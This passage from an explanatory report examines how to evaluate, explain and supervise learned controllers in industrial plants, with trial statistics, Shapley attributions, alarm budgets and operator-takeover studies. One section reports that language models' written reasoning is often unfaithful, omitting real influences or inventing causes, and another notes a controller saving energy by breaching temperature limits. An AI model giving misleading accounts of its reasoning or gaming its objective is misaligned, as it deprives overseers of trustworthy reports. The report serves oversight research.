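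The date of the baseline also affects the measured savings. Preparing a site for a learned system often involves repairing sensors and retuning control loops, which saves energy by itself. If the baseline predates this work, the savings attributed to the model will include those from the maintenance.

A system can also save energy by doing its job badly. On a small test rig with 22 servers, Zhan and colleagues found that two of the rival learning methods used less energy but did poorly at keeping the air below its temperature limit. Any report of savings therefore needs to include the record of limit violations and, for a chemical plant, the quality and quantity of the product.

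On days assigned to the model, it is fairer to count every hour as the model's, including hours when the fallback controller took over. Suppose the model hands back control on the hottest afternoons. If the analyst counts those hours as the old controller's, the model's results improve because its average covers only the easy conditions.

None of the results in the table comes from an independent evaluator. Google and Meta measured their own systems, and Yokogawa sells the one at ENEOS. Trane, which provided the rules that BCOOLER competed against, was a partner in the project. The data-centre company Global Data Solutions supported the Chinese study, partly funded it and employed four of its authors. The figures may still be right, and such trials would be difficult to run without the owner's help. But an owner can make favourable choices harder by fixing the schedule, the meters and the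 method of analysis before the trial begins. Zhan and colleagues, for example, selected periods with similar server loads for their short comparisons. Selecting periods after seeing the data can favour one side, even unintentionally.

### How many days a trial needs

A trial has to be long enough for the saving to stand out from ordinary variation. If two controllers run on separate days, the usual estimate of the number of days each one needs is

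n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variation ÷ saving)²

The variation is the standard deviation of daily energy use, as a percentage of the average. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning that if the model had no effect, the trial would still report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a saving that really exists. For a 9% saving when daily energy varies by 12%:

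n = 2 × 7.84 × (12 ÷ 9)² ≈ 28

Each controller needs about 28 days of testing, and the whole trial takes eight weeks. Detecting a 5% saving would take 91 days per controller, or about half a year in total. If a vendor claims to have measured a 5% saving in two weeks, the difference was probably due to the weather.

Correcting for temperature and load shortens the trial because it accounts for part of the variation. If it reduces the unexplained variation from 12% to 6%, detecting the 9% saving takes only seven days per controller. A longer trial would still be wise, since one week doesn't cover the range of conditions in a year.

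The formula assumes that each day is independent of the others, but a hot day usually follows another hot day. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.5, then 28 consecutive days provide about as much information as nine independent ones. A trial that ran one controller for a single block and then the other would therefore need about three times as many days as the formula gives. Alternating the controllers daily makes the correlation useful, because each day is compared with days that had similar weather. Each controller also runs on every day of the week once a fortnight.

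A distillation column or a large building may take days to settle after a change, in which case switching controllers weekly would be better than switching daily. Neither schedule can isolate each controller's effect on equipment wear, since both controllers use the same pumps.

### Why a clean trial says little about rare events

Eight weeks may be enough to measure an energy saving, but it is far too short to show that a serious failure is rare. If dangerous events happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none during a trial is

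chance of none = exp(−rate × length of trial)

This falls to 5% when the rate is about 3 divided by the length of the trial. Any lower rate could easily have produced a clean record. The upper limits are surprisingly high:

| Record without an event | Rate it can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 35 days, as at ENEOS in 2022 | 31 a year |
| 2,000 hours, as in the Chinese server rooms | 13 a year |
| Four years, as at ENEOS by 2026 | One every 16 months |

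The true rates are probably much lower, but the clean records alone don't establish that. To show with the same confidence that an event happens less than once a century, a plant would have to run for 300 years without one. The calculation is also optimistic. Engineers watch a trial closely and may postpone it when equipment is faulty or the weather is extreme, which is when a model is most likely to fail.

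Engineers can learn more from how close the plant came to its limits than from whether it broke them. If a temperature limit is 25°C, a trial that peaked at 22°C is more reassuring than one that reached 24.9°C on ten occasions, although neither broke the limit. The number of actions the safety filter blocked is useful for the same reason. Engineers can also create rare conditions deliberately, by feeding the model a false sensor reading in the simulator or by cutting its network connection on a quiet day to see whether the fallback controller takes over.

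## Explaining a decision that operators cannot follow

No trial covers every situation, so someone will eventually have to judge an action that the tests never produced. The ENEOS operators were in this position when the policy moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. An explanation might have reassured them, rightly in this case, but an equally convincing one could have reassured them about a bad action. Explanations should therefore be judged by whether they help people tell good actions from bad ones, not by how comfortable they make people feel.

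### Why a decision is hard to follow

The most obvious reason operators cannot follow a decision is the number of inputs. An operator can see that a pressure is high, but the cooling model described earlier used 50 readings together, so whether that pressure is wrong may depend on the other 49. Access to the code doesn't help much, because the code only multiplies and adds a large set of learned numbers. Secrecy is a different problem, because a supplier may keep an ordinary controller's logic confidential, but its own engineers can still explain it.

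Coordinated actions are hard to judge one at a time. To judge any one of the cooling model's twelve settings, a person has to consider the other eleven. For example, the model's heavy use of the towers would have looked wasteful to someone who didn't also check the chillers.

Operators find it difficult to learn from results that are delayed. For *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (2024), Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues worked with operators in mining and paper pulp, where the process responds slowly to each adjustment. Engineers measure this with a time constant, the time a process takes to complete about 63% of its response. If the time constant is two hours, 22% of an action's effect is visible after half an hour. A model on a five-minute cycle has made six more decisions by then, and the operator can't tell which decision caused the latest reading.

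An operator who watches a model for a month learns how it usually behaves, but retraining can make that knowledge out of date. If engineers retrain the model every day, nobody has more than a day's experience with the version in control.

### What operators, engineers and investigators need

An operator who sees a strange action has to decide whether to stop the model now. That requires a forecast of how close the plant will come to its limits and what will happen if the fallback controller takes over. This forecast is much more useful than knowing why the model chose 43°F instead of 44°F.

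An engineer wants to know whether the model is wrong in general, and has days instead of minutes to find out. The engineer can study thousands of decisions and feed the model invented readings.

After an accident, an investigator has to establish what happened in that particular case. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report on nuclear plants, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) say that operators need automation whose behaviour they can understand and predict, while licence holders and regulators need to be able to trace how and why it failed.

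Good records help an investigator more than any explanation method. With a complete log and the version of the model that made the decision, the investigator can run the decision again and change one reading at a time. If engineers overwrite that version with a newer one, nobody can repeat the decision. BCOOLER chose at random in 5% of its decisions, so repeating one of those also requires the random numbers it used.

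| Method | Question it answers | Who benefits most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Which readings moved the output? | Engineer | Arbitrary when sensors move together |
| Simpler model fitted to the policy | Roughly what rule does it follow? | Engineer | Differs from the policy in unusual states |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the decision? | Investigator, engineer | May describe an impossible state |
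| Predicted course with and without the action | What happens if I stop it? | Operator | Only as good as the simulator |
| Controller simple enough to read | What exactly is the rule? | All three | May perform worse or grow too large to read |

### A Shapley attribution with two sensors

An attribution is a number that measures how much one input contributed to a model's output. The most widely used kind is the Shapley value, which was developed in game theory to divide a payoff fairly among players. Software for calculating it is usually called SHAP.

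Suppose a model sets a valve using sensors A and B. The output is 50% with neither reading, 56% with A alone, 52% with B alone and 64% with both. A's contribution depends on whether it comes before or after B, so the method averages over both orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 56 − 50 = 6 | 64 − 56 = 8 |
| B first, then A | 64 − 52 = 12 | 52 − 50 = 2 |
| Average | 9 | 5 |

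A receives 9 and B receives 5, which add up to the full change of 14. However, A alone adds only 6 and B alone only 2. The other 6 points appear only when the model has both readings, and the method splits them equally. Someone who sees only the scores 9 and 5 can't tell that the sensors interact.

For more than two sensors, the value for sensor j is

sum over every set S of the other sensors of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [output with S and j − output with S]

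where n is the number of sensors and |S| is the number in the set. With two sensors, each order has a weight of one half. With 50 readings there are about a quadrillion combinations, so the software has to approximate.

### When sensors move together

A model trained on two sensors always needs a value for both, so the phrase "without B" is misleading. The software usually replaces B's reading with readings from other times. Suppose A and B are thermometers in the same pipe and both read seven degrees above normal. To get the output for A alone, the software gives the model A's high reading and a normal reading for B. The two readings never differed that much in the training data, so the model's output is unreliable.

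The attributions depend on that guess. If the model returned 60% instead of 56% for A alone, A's share would rise to 11 and B's would fall to 3, even though the model would still set the valve to 64% in the real situation.

Three models could even behave identically in the plant and have completely different attributions. Let A and B stand for degrees above normal, with both equal to 7:

| Model | Output | A's share | B's share |
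|---|---|---|---|
| 50 + 2 × A | 64 | 14 | 0 |
| 50 + 2 × B | 64 | 0 | 14 |
| 50 + A + B | 64 | 7 | 7 |

Retraining could replace one of these models with another. An engineer might then conclude that the policy had changed or a thermometer had failed, even though every action was the same as before. The difference would matter only if the thermometers disagreed, because the model in the top row would follow a faulty A completely and the one below it would ignore A.

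Filling the gap with the value that normally accompanies A avoids impossible combinations, but either thermometer alone then gives 64%, so each receives 7 points even if the model ignores one of them. A better solution is to treat the two thermometers as a single input, "pipe temperature", which receives all 14 points. Engineers can then test separately what happens when one thermometer fails.

An attribution also describes the model, not the plant. For a model trained on Box's frothing log, it would correctly show that high pressure lowers the predicted yield, even though high pressure does not lower the yield in the actual process.

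### The compressed-air study

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) applied several of these methods to one learned policy. They studied a tool factory's compressed-air supply, which has two variable-speed compressors and one fixed-speed compressor, each rated at 30 kW, and about 5 cubic metres of storage.

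The policy was a neural network that received the air pressure, a forecast of demand and the current output of each compressor, and returned a setpoint for each compressor. Its look-ahead ranged from 5 to 25 seconds, depending on the version. The researchers built a simulator from two weeks of measurements and trained the policy only in simulation. The reward subtracted the cost of electricity, a penalty for pressure above the target and a penalty for switching the fixed-speed compressor too often.

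They examined the policy in three ways. In one, a perturbation test, they held the pressure at values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar, raised the forecast demand step by step and plotted the response. The output rose smoothly with one compressor, but with three it jumped at certain levels of demand as the policy brought in another machine, much as a conventional scheduler would.

The gradient test measured how much a tiny change in each input would alter the action, averaged over 800 random states. Shapley values were also calculated for 120 states, using 1,024 random states to fill in missing inputs. Both methods ranked pressure as the most important input, usually followed by the nearest demand forecast. The policy raised the compressors' output at minimum pressure and lowered it at maximum pressure. This matters because the reward as printed has no penalty for low pressure, so a policy that only saved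 electricity might have let the pressure sag.

The two methods sometimes disagreed. With three compressors and a 15-second forecast, the Shapley values ranked the output of one compressor above the nearest forecast, while the gradients ranked it below. The rankings can differ without either being wrong, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while a Shapley value compares the actual reading with a range of others.

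The researchers also analysed a policy after only five rounds of training. The attributions ranked one compressor's output as its most important input, above the pressure. They concluded that attributions are informative only once a policy is reasonably competent. An engineer could instead treat an implausible ranking like this one as a sign of a bad policy. A policy with a plausible ranking can still be bad, because it can respond mainly to pressure but by the wrong amount.

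Some findings were ambiguous. Having the fixed-speed compressor off tended to reduce the policy's total output, which seems backwards. Bezold and colleagues suggested a possible reason and advised caution. They calculated the Shapley values for the sum of all the compressor setpoints, so the values can't explain why the policy started one particular compressor, which is what an operator would probably ask. The perturbation test also fed the network separate, static states, even though the network had a memory of earlier readings.

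On one representative day, the policy used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller, whose logic is proprietary. It did so by keeping the average pressure lower while staying under the 8-bar limit. Bezold and colleagues tested the policy on recorded data, not on the compressors, and left a comparison over more days to later work. They consider it suitable for real use, but no operator used the explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations would help anyone decide when to stop the policy.

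### Simpler copies, what-ifs and forecasts

Engineers can also fit a simpler model to the policy's decisions and read that instead. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) used decision trees to copy two AI agents in a simulated search-and-rescue task, with 83% to 100% accuracy. If a plant's model made 288 decisions a day, a copy with 95% accuracy would get about 14 of them wrong. Bezold and colleagues also warn that readable substitutes may be reliable only in situations that are common in the training data. The copy is therefore most likely to mislead operators in the unusual situations where they need it.

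A counterfactual describes what would have changed the decision. For example, a cooling model might have run one fewer pump if the outdoor temperature had been half a degree lower. If the thermometer is only accurate to one degree, the investigator learns that measurement error could have changed the decision.

In process control, it is more useful to ask how a different action would change the outcome. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) answers such questions for a simulation of four connected water tanks fed by two pumps. One language model translates the question into a calculation, and another describes the result. A user can ask what would happen if a pump stayed at a different voltage for several minutes, or if a simple on-off controller replaced the policy.

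Users can also ask for "more cautious" behaviour, which the system turns into a number α:

new action = previous new action + α × (policy's action − previous new action)

Suppose the policy raises a pump from 4 to 6 volts in one step. With α = 0.5, the cautious version goes to 5 volts, then 5.5, then 5.75. The simulator then shows how the slower change affects the water levels. Kim and colleagues found that the system matched questions to the right tool 96.7% of the time. That figure measures how often the system understood the question and doesn't show whether the answer helped an operator.

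For an operator deciding whether to stop a model, the most useful display would be a chart showing the limit and two forecasts, one with the model still in control and one with the fallback taking over now. A forecast with no control action would be the wrong comparison, because stopping the model starts the fallback. The display should also show how accurate its recent forecasts were, because a simulator with the wrong outlet flow would produce a forecast that looks convincing but is wrong.

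In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues gave participants a simulated distillation unit with six possible faults. Those who saw predictions of upcoming alarms found the cause faster than the others but no more accurately, so the forecasts did not improve their understanding.

A controller simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, a table of rules or a weighted sum of a few readings, needs no separate explanation. However, a tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 endings. An investigator could follow the one path the controller took, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind.

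### Whether explanations improve decisions

The best evidence that explanations help comes from a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers to inspect 200 product images each for defects. Every worker saw the AI's quality score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking where the AI had located the possible defect.

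| Siemens workers | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |

The AI alone scored 95.6% on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to good and defective products. Workers who used the AI without heatmaps did worse than the AI alone, partly because they rejected correct predictions. The heatmaps didn't slow the workers down.

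Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions. Heatmaps again raised balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%, because the radiologists who had them accepted more of the AI's correct predictions. But they overruled only 50.8% of its wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those who saw just the score. The heatmaps seem, if anything, to have made them worse at catching errors, which is the job of someone supervising a plant.

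The quality of the explanation matters too. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* describes two experiments on spotting faulty chocolate bars. Highlighting sped up the work, but its effect on errors depended heavily on whether the AI's decision and the highlighted area were correct.

Across many studies, explanations improve people's performance very little on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 7,706 participants who received AI advice with or without an explanation. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, which would put an average person with an explanation ahead of about 54% of people without one. The improvement was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk.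 Counterfactuals had an effect of −0.02 and attributions 0.11, but the differences between types of explanation could be due to chance. All the studies involved choosing between categories, so none tested decisions about a running process.

A heatmap is also easier to check than sensor attributions, because a worker can look at the marked spot and see whether a component is missing. An operator who learns that pressure contributed 9 points and temperature 5 has nothing to compare those numbers with. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) makes a similar point about factory floors, where data scientists can interpret attributions but operators can rarely act on them.

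Brorsson and colleagues hid a model's forecast from 14 control-room operators and asked them to predict it from the explanations. Of the 13 operators whose approach they report, only four used the explanations as intended. The others looked at the sensors they normally rely on and predicted what the process would do instead of what the model would forecast. In the mining plant, all the operators had trouble finding the right information because the display left out sensors they usually check. The study had no comparison group, so it shows a problem with the display but can't measure its effect on decisions.

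Results from nuclear simulators suggest that a system becomes harder to explain as it takes on more of the work. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews. Displays that showed what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components, but this benefit did not appear when it carried out whole procedures. A policy that coordinates twelve settings is more like an automated procedure than a single interlock, although none of the automation in these experiments was a learned model.

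An explanation can also be clear without affecting the operator's decision. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), seafarers found an assistant's output easy to understand but said it was unlikely to change their decisions. The assistant may have been useless, or the seafarers may have been sensibly cautious about a prototype.

More persuasive explanations can do harm. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard for people checking warnings of attacks on drones. Participants rated the chatbot slightly more helpful and relied on it more, but made no better decisions. Some abandoned a correct judgement to agree with the AI when it was wrong. A plant that adds a chat window to its control screen should test it with deliberately wrong recommendations, because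 satisfaction ratings wouldn't reveal this problem.

### The reasons a language model gives

A language model can give a fluent reason for any action, and many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The evidence doesn't support treating that text as a record of how the model decided.

Engineers can test a model's written reasoning by asking it opposite questions. Suppose an engineer asks whether valve A is more likely to be stuck than valve B, and later whether B is more likely to be stuck than A. If the model answers yes both times with a sensible argument for each, at least one argument can't be the real reason. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for such contradictions and finds that models trained to reason at length do better than others but are still not entirely faithful. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*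 (2025) concludes that written reasoning may offer some insight into a model's internal process but often reflects it inaccurately.

Other researchers have altered the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. If corrupting the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the reasoning probably wasn't producing it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews this work and finds that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. In one set of tests, three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, but those tests covered only one type of misleading hint in exam-style questions. A model can also appear faithful while leaving out a factor that influenced it. This omission is hard to detect because everything the model did write may be true.

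Stated reasons are still useful as leads. If the model gives a sticking coolant valve as the cause, an operator can check the valve whether or not that was the actual basis for the model's decision. *FaultExplainer* (2024) found that language models gave plausible and useful explanations of plant faults but occasionally made things up. For an investigation, the log should keep the exact summary the model received as well as its answer. Engineers can then remove one item from the summary, such as a pressure trend, and run the model several times to see whether its decision changes.

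### Should a model have to explain itself before it gets control?

Some researchers argue that a system should explain its decisions. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) points out that facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort and have to account for failures to tenants and regulators, which they can't do if they don't understand the decision. Operators who distrust a system will also turn it off, losing the savings it provides. ITEA's *EXPLAIN Guidebook*, written for the process industries, adds that people may misinterpret, misuse or ignore recommendations that come without a clear explanation.

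A vendor could satisfy this requirement with a screen of attributions that improves nobody's decisions. CISA and its partner agencies doubt that current explanation tools are sufficient for OT, and Haag's results give little reason for more confidence. Greater trust is a good goal only if the model deserves it.

It is easier to defend the narrower requirement that operators should at least know that the automation exists, what it is meant to do and when it is acting. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers intentionally designed an automatic flight-control function to operate out of the pilots' sight. Two of the aircraft crashed after that function repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots needed to know about the function and how to stop it, which would not have required a list of attributions.

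Others would allow only models that people can read. Their best argument is that a readable controller shows exactly how it decides, which an added explanation can only approximate. The loss in performance may also be small, as the results for PCA and for the fixed rules in Alhazmi's simulated plant suggest.

But BCOOLER saved energy compared with retuned rules, and the ENEOS policy ran a column that conventional control had not managed well. A ban on opaque models would have ruled out both. Neither project published a comparison with a readable learned controller, so we can't tell whether the opacity was necessary. A readable controller can also be wrong. For example, a one-line formula fitted to the frothing log would still lower the pressure when it shouldn't.

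The remaining option is to rely on tested behaviour and external limits. A safety filter blocks a bad action whether or not anyone understands why the model proposed it, and an owner can measure how often the filter does so. But this approach does not cover conditions nobody thought to test or hazards nobody wrote into the limits.

This last approach has the best support for slow, well-understood equipment, provided that testing includes some of the methods above. The cooling researchers had to change one setting at a time and look at the response to discover that their networks were ignoring the settings, because ordinary accuracy figures had not revealed the problem. It is reasonable to require such tests for every new version, along with records complete enough to repeat any decision, and to choose a readable controller whenever it performs about as well.

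Operators should also be free to stop the model without first proving that it is wrong. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of an operator who has a spare pump ready and ignores a warning to replace the current one, to find out whether the warning was right. Operators could learn about a cooling model in the same way by switching it off for an afternoon, which would use a little extra electricity. For a reactor, they should run that kind of experiment in a simulator. A persuasive explanation does not justify giving the model a wider range than its tests and limits support.

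## Keeping operators able to supervise and take over

An operator who is free to stop a model still has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause and run the plant afterwards. A reliable model makes this harder because it leaves the operator with little to do and few chances to practise. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out that designers leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. People also have to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where these problems persist.

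### Why people supervise reliable systems badly

According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little on it changes. That figure comes from research on watch-keeping tasks, so the time may differ in a control room, but a shift is many times longer. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy a number without noticing what it is. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the readings, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working.

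Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking it. An operator may carry out a wrong recommendation, or overlook a rising level because no alarm has sounded. The radiologists described earlier accepted almost half of the AI's wrong predictions when they had heatmaps. This bias is partly a reasonable response to experience. If a model is right 999 times in 1,000 and each check takes a minute, an operator who checks every output spends nearly 17 hours per error, on average.

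Manual skill also fades. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that someone who has only monitored for a long time may control the plant like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections. Operators usually take over after something has gone wrong, when they need the most skill. The first operators of a newly automated plant can draw on years of manual work, so the loss may not show until they retire.

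A good controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it. Suppose a tank's outlet slowly clogs and the model reduces the inflow to hold the level at 70%. The level looks normal for weeks. Once the inflow reaches the minimum that the upstream unit can deliver, the level starts to rise, and the operator who takes over can't reduce the inflow any further.

### Too many alarms

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) explains in a guide to alarm management that until the 1970s, every alarm took up space on a control-room panel and engineers had to justify it. Adding an alarm in software takes almost no effort, so control rooms easily end up with too many.

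ProcessOnline's *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2* describes how engineers following that alarm standard should screen each proposed alarm. An alarm has to indicate an abnormal condition, require the operator to act, and not duplicate another alarm. Its priority depends on how severe the consequences are and how much time the operator has to respond. Many messages from a learned model would fail this screening. For example, a notice that the model has changed a setpoint belongs in a log if the operator doesn't need to act on it.

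Learned detectors can easily add more alarms than operators can handle. The detector in the earlier example raised about seven false alarms a day. Twenty such detectors would raise a false alarm about every ten minutes, and investigating each one for five minutes would take half of an operator's time. The load is also uneven, because a single fault can set off dozens of alarms within a few minutes, which engineers call an alarm flood.

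### A time budget for a rising tank

Suppose a tank's level must stay below 80% and is rising by 0.5 percentage points a minute. An alarm at 77% gives the operator 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 minutes. In its alarm standard, IEC (2014), the international electrical standards body, divides the operator's response into detecting, diagnosing and responding. With invented times for each, the budget might be:

| Step | Minutes |
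|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 |
| Diagnose why the level is rising | 5 |
| Act, and wait for the inflow to stop | 2 |
| Total | 8 |

The level would reach 81% before the inflow stopped. Either the alarm has to sound at least 8 × 0.5 = 4 points below the limit, at 76% or lower, or the response has to be automatic, such as an interlock that closes the inlet.

Even an alarm at 76% leaves no spare time, and if eight minutes is the average response time, many responses will take longer. Engineers should instead set the alarm using a slow but realistic response time. If 19 out of 20 practice runs finish within 12 minutes, the alarm should sound at 74%.

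The calculation also has to use the fastest rise the model could cause. If the model is allowed to open the inlet far enough to raise the level by 2 points a minute, an alarm at 76% leaves the operator two minutes. Restoring the eight minutes would mean moving the alarm to 64%, where it might sound during normal operation. Capping the inflow so that the level can't rise so fast would usually be better.

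Safety engineers are cautious about relying on operators, even when there is plenty of time. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a consultancy paper on alarms, gives 90% as a representative chance that an operator responds successfully. This figure applies only if there are ample signs of the problem, the operator is trained, someone is always monitoring the process, and there are more than 20 minutes to perform the shutdown. For the tank, allowing 20 minutes means setting the alarm at 70%. If the level got out of control five times a year, an operator with a 90% success rate would fail about once every two years.

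### When a human in the loop is a real safeguard

A person in the loop is a safeguard only if that person can detect a bad action, has time to prevent the harm, and has the skill and permission to do so. An owner can describe a system as having a human in the loop even when none of this is true. For example, an operator might approve each inflow to a tank after checking the same stuck level sensor that the model uses. The approvals would be logged, but they would not make the tank any safer.

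Approving an action beforehand has a different time limit from correcting one afterwards, because the plant must stay safe while the model waits for an answer. For the tank, the current inflow must be safe to leave unchanged for as long as the operator might take to answer. If it isn't, the system needs an automatic response for when nobody answers.

Owners can test whether the safeguard works by giving operators bad recommendations in a simulator and timing their responses. If an operator catches all 20 in a test, the operator's true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The test would also overstate performance, because people who know they are being tested pay more attention than they would on a quiet night shift.

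### The formaldehyde plant experiment

The most detailed control-room evidence on AI support comes from a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups and analysed data from 87 of them. The first group had paper procedures and alarms without priorities. The second had alarms ranked by priority, and the third had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the same tools as the third, plus an AI system that detected faults early, described their likely consequences and suggested a shortened procedure.

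Each participant dealt with three faults. In the simplest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed and the participant had to set the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. In the third, a temperature control failed and set off an alarm flood, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The researchers measured how quickly people took manual control, how long they took to clear the alarm, how accurately they set the controls and whether they failed.

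| Fault | Effect of ranking the alarms | Effect of adding AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | Fewer alarms, no clear change in speed or failures | Faster takeover and recovery, fewer alarms, no clear change in failures |
| Nitrogen supply | No clear change | Faster and more accurate, milder consequences, no clear change in failures |
| Temperature control, with alarm flood | Fewer failures | No clear change in speed or failures |

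AI support helped people handle the two simpler faults faster but had little effect in the alarm flood, where they needed help most. Ranking the alarms, a much simpler measure, reduced failures in the flood. The evidence for that reduction is only moderately strong (p = 0.034), and the researchers made 31 comparisons between those two groups, so one or two would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. Moving the procedures from paper to a screen changed little.

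*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 participants who had on-screen procedures, about half of whom also had AI support. Those with the AI reported less workload and performed better overall, but the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. The AI group also scored lower on situational awareness (knowing what the plant is doing and what it will do next). The paper's abstract contradicts this result, stating that awareness increased. During the alarm flood, the AI group became less accurate and reported a higher workload.

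Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, suggest that awareness may fall as operators become too dependent on the system's guidance. Eye tracking fits that explanation, since participants with the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures. However, Abbas and colleagues found that participants in the AI group who more often acknowledged the suggestions tended to score higher on awareness, so following the AI doesn't seem to reduce awareness in everyone.

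The experiment provides little evidence about the long-term problems Bainbridge described. Participants had an hour of training and an hour of testing, so they had no long-practised skill to lose. In the first two scenarios, the fault began 60 seconds after the start, before anyone's attention could fade. Participants also took over from ordinary automatic controls, not from a learned policy that had coordinated many settings for months.

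### Evidence on taking over after a failure

A better test of takeover would compare people who had been controlling the process with people who had only been watching it. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used a similar design, testing manual, intermediate, adaptable and automatic control in a simplified process simulation with a variety of faults. An owner could have some crews run a simulator by hand for several hours while others supervise the model, then give both groups the same fault.

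In aviation, the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR wrote a takeover scenario around the Airbus A330's fuel system, which normally needs almost no input from the crew. Failures in the automation partly hide a more serious fault, so the crew has to diagnose the problem as well as take control. The same idea would suit a plant drill, for example with a failed sensor that hides a blocked outlet. Aviation results are hard to apply to plants, though, because an operator can often shut the process down, while a pilot has to keep the aircraft flying. Results from driving are even harder to apply, because a driver may have only seconds to take the wheel and rarely has to diagnose a fault first.

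### Three ways to involve a person

| Arrangement | Workload | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | High and constant | The operator approves without checking |
| Approve exceptions only | Low on most days, then many requests at once | The system doesn't recognise an exception, or the operator lacks the background to judge it |
| Supervise with a stop control | Very low until something goes wrong | The operator notices too late or hesitates to stop the model |

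Requiring operators to approve each action suits decisions that are rare, important and slow, such as starting a large compressor. It works badly for a model that acts every five minutes. At 30 seconds each, the 288 daily approvals would take 2.4 hours. If one recommendation in 3,000 were dangerous, operators would approve safe ones for about ten days before seeing a dangerous one. Requiring approval could also make engineers less careful about the automatic limits, because they would expect an operator to catch what the limits miss.

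Requiring operators to check a computer's decisions can cancel out the benefit of automation. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer's. The owner of a system with this problem could remove either the approval step or the model.

Having operators approve only exceptions makes better use of their attention. The model acts alone in ordinary conditions but needs approval in unusual ones, such as the earlier example of disagreeing thermometers. A separate check should decide what counts as an exception, because a model can produce a wrong output with high confidence. If nobody answers a request within three minutes, it should expire, and the plant should keep its current setting if that is safe or switch to the fallback controller if not. Treating silence as approval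 would let actions through when the operator is busiest.

Supervising with a stop control suits slow, well-understood processes with strong automatic limits, such as office cooling. The operator monitors overall results instead of individual actions and relies on alarms to detect trouble, so the time allowed for stepping in has to include the alarm's delay.

### What the screen has to show

An operator needs to see at once whether the model, the fallback controller or a person is in control. For each important measurement, the screen should show the current value, the target, the limit and the estimated time to reach the limit. It should also show how much the controls are compensating. With the clogged outlet, the level would look normal, but a graph of the inflow would show weeks of steady decline.

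The most useful warnings about the model would show that the safety filter keeps changing the model's actions, that a sensor has stopped updating, or that a setting has reached the end of its range. Bainbridge argues that automatic systems should fail obviously instead of gradually getting worse in a way that is hard to notice. Bainbridge also passes on a suggestion to wire the displays of the main measurements directly, so operators still have them if the computer fails.

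Small faults in a display can have large effects. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes what went wrong during the formaldehyde experiment. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. Several didn't notice the AI's suggestion at first, and some skipped crucial steps while using it.

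Many participants preferred the ordinary procedures and turned to the AI only when time was short. Some tried to follow both, got confused when the two seemed to conflict, and stopped using the AI. A plant should therefore resolve any disagreement between the model's advice and its written procedures before putting the model into service. If the model is right, engineers should change the procedure.

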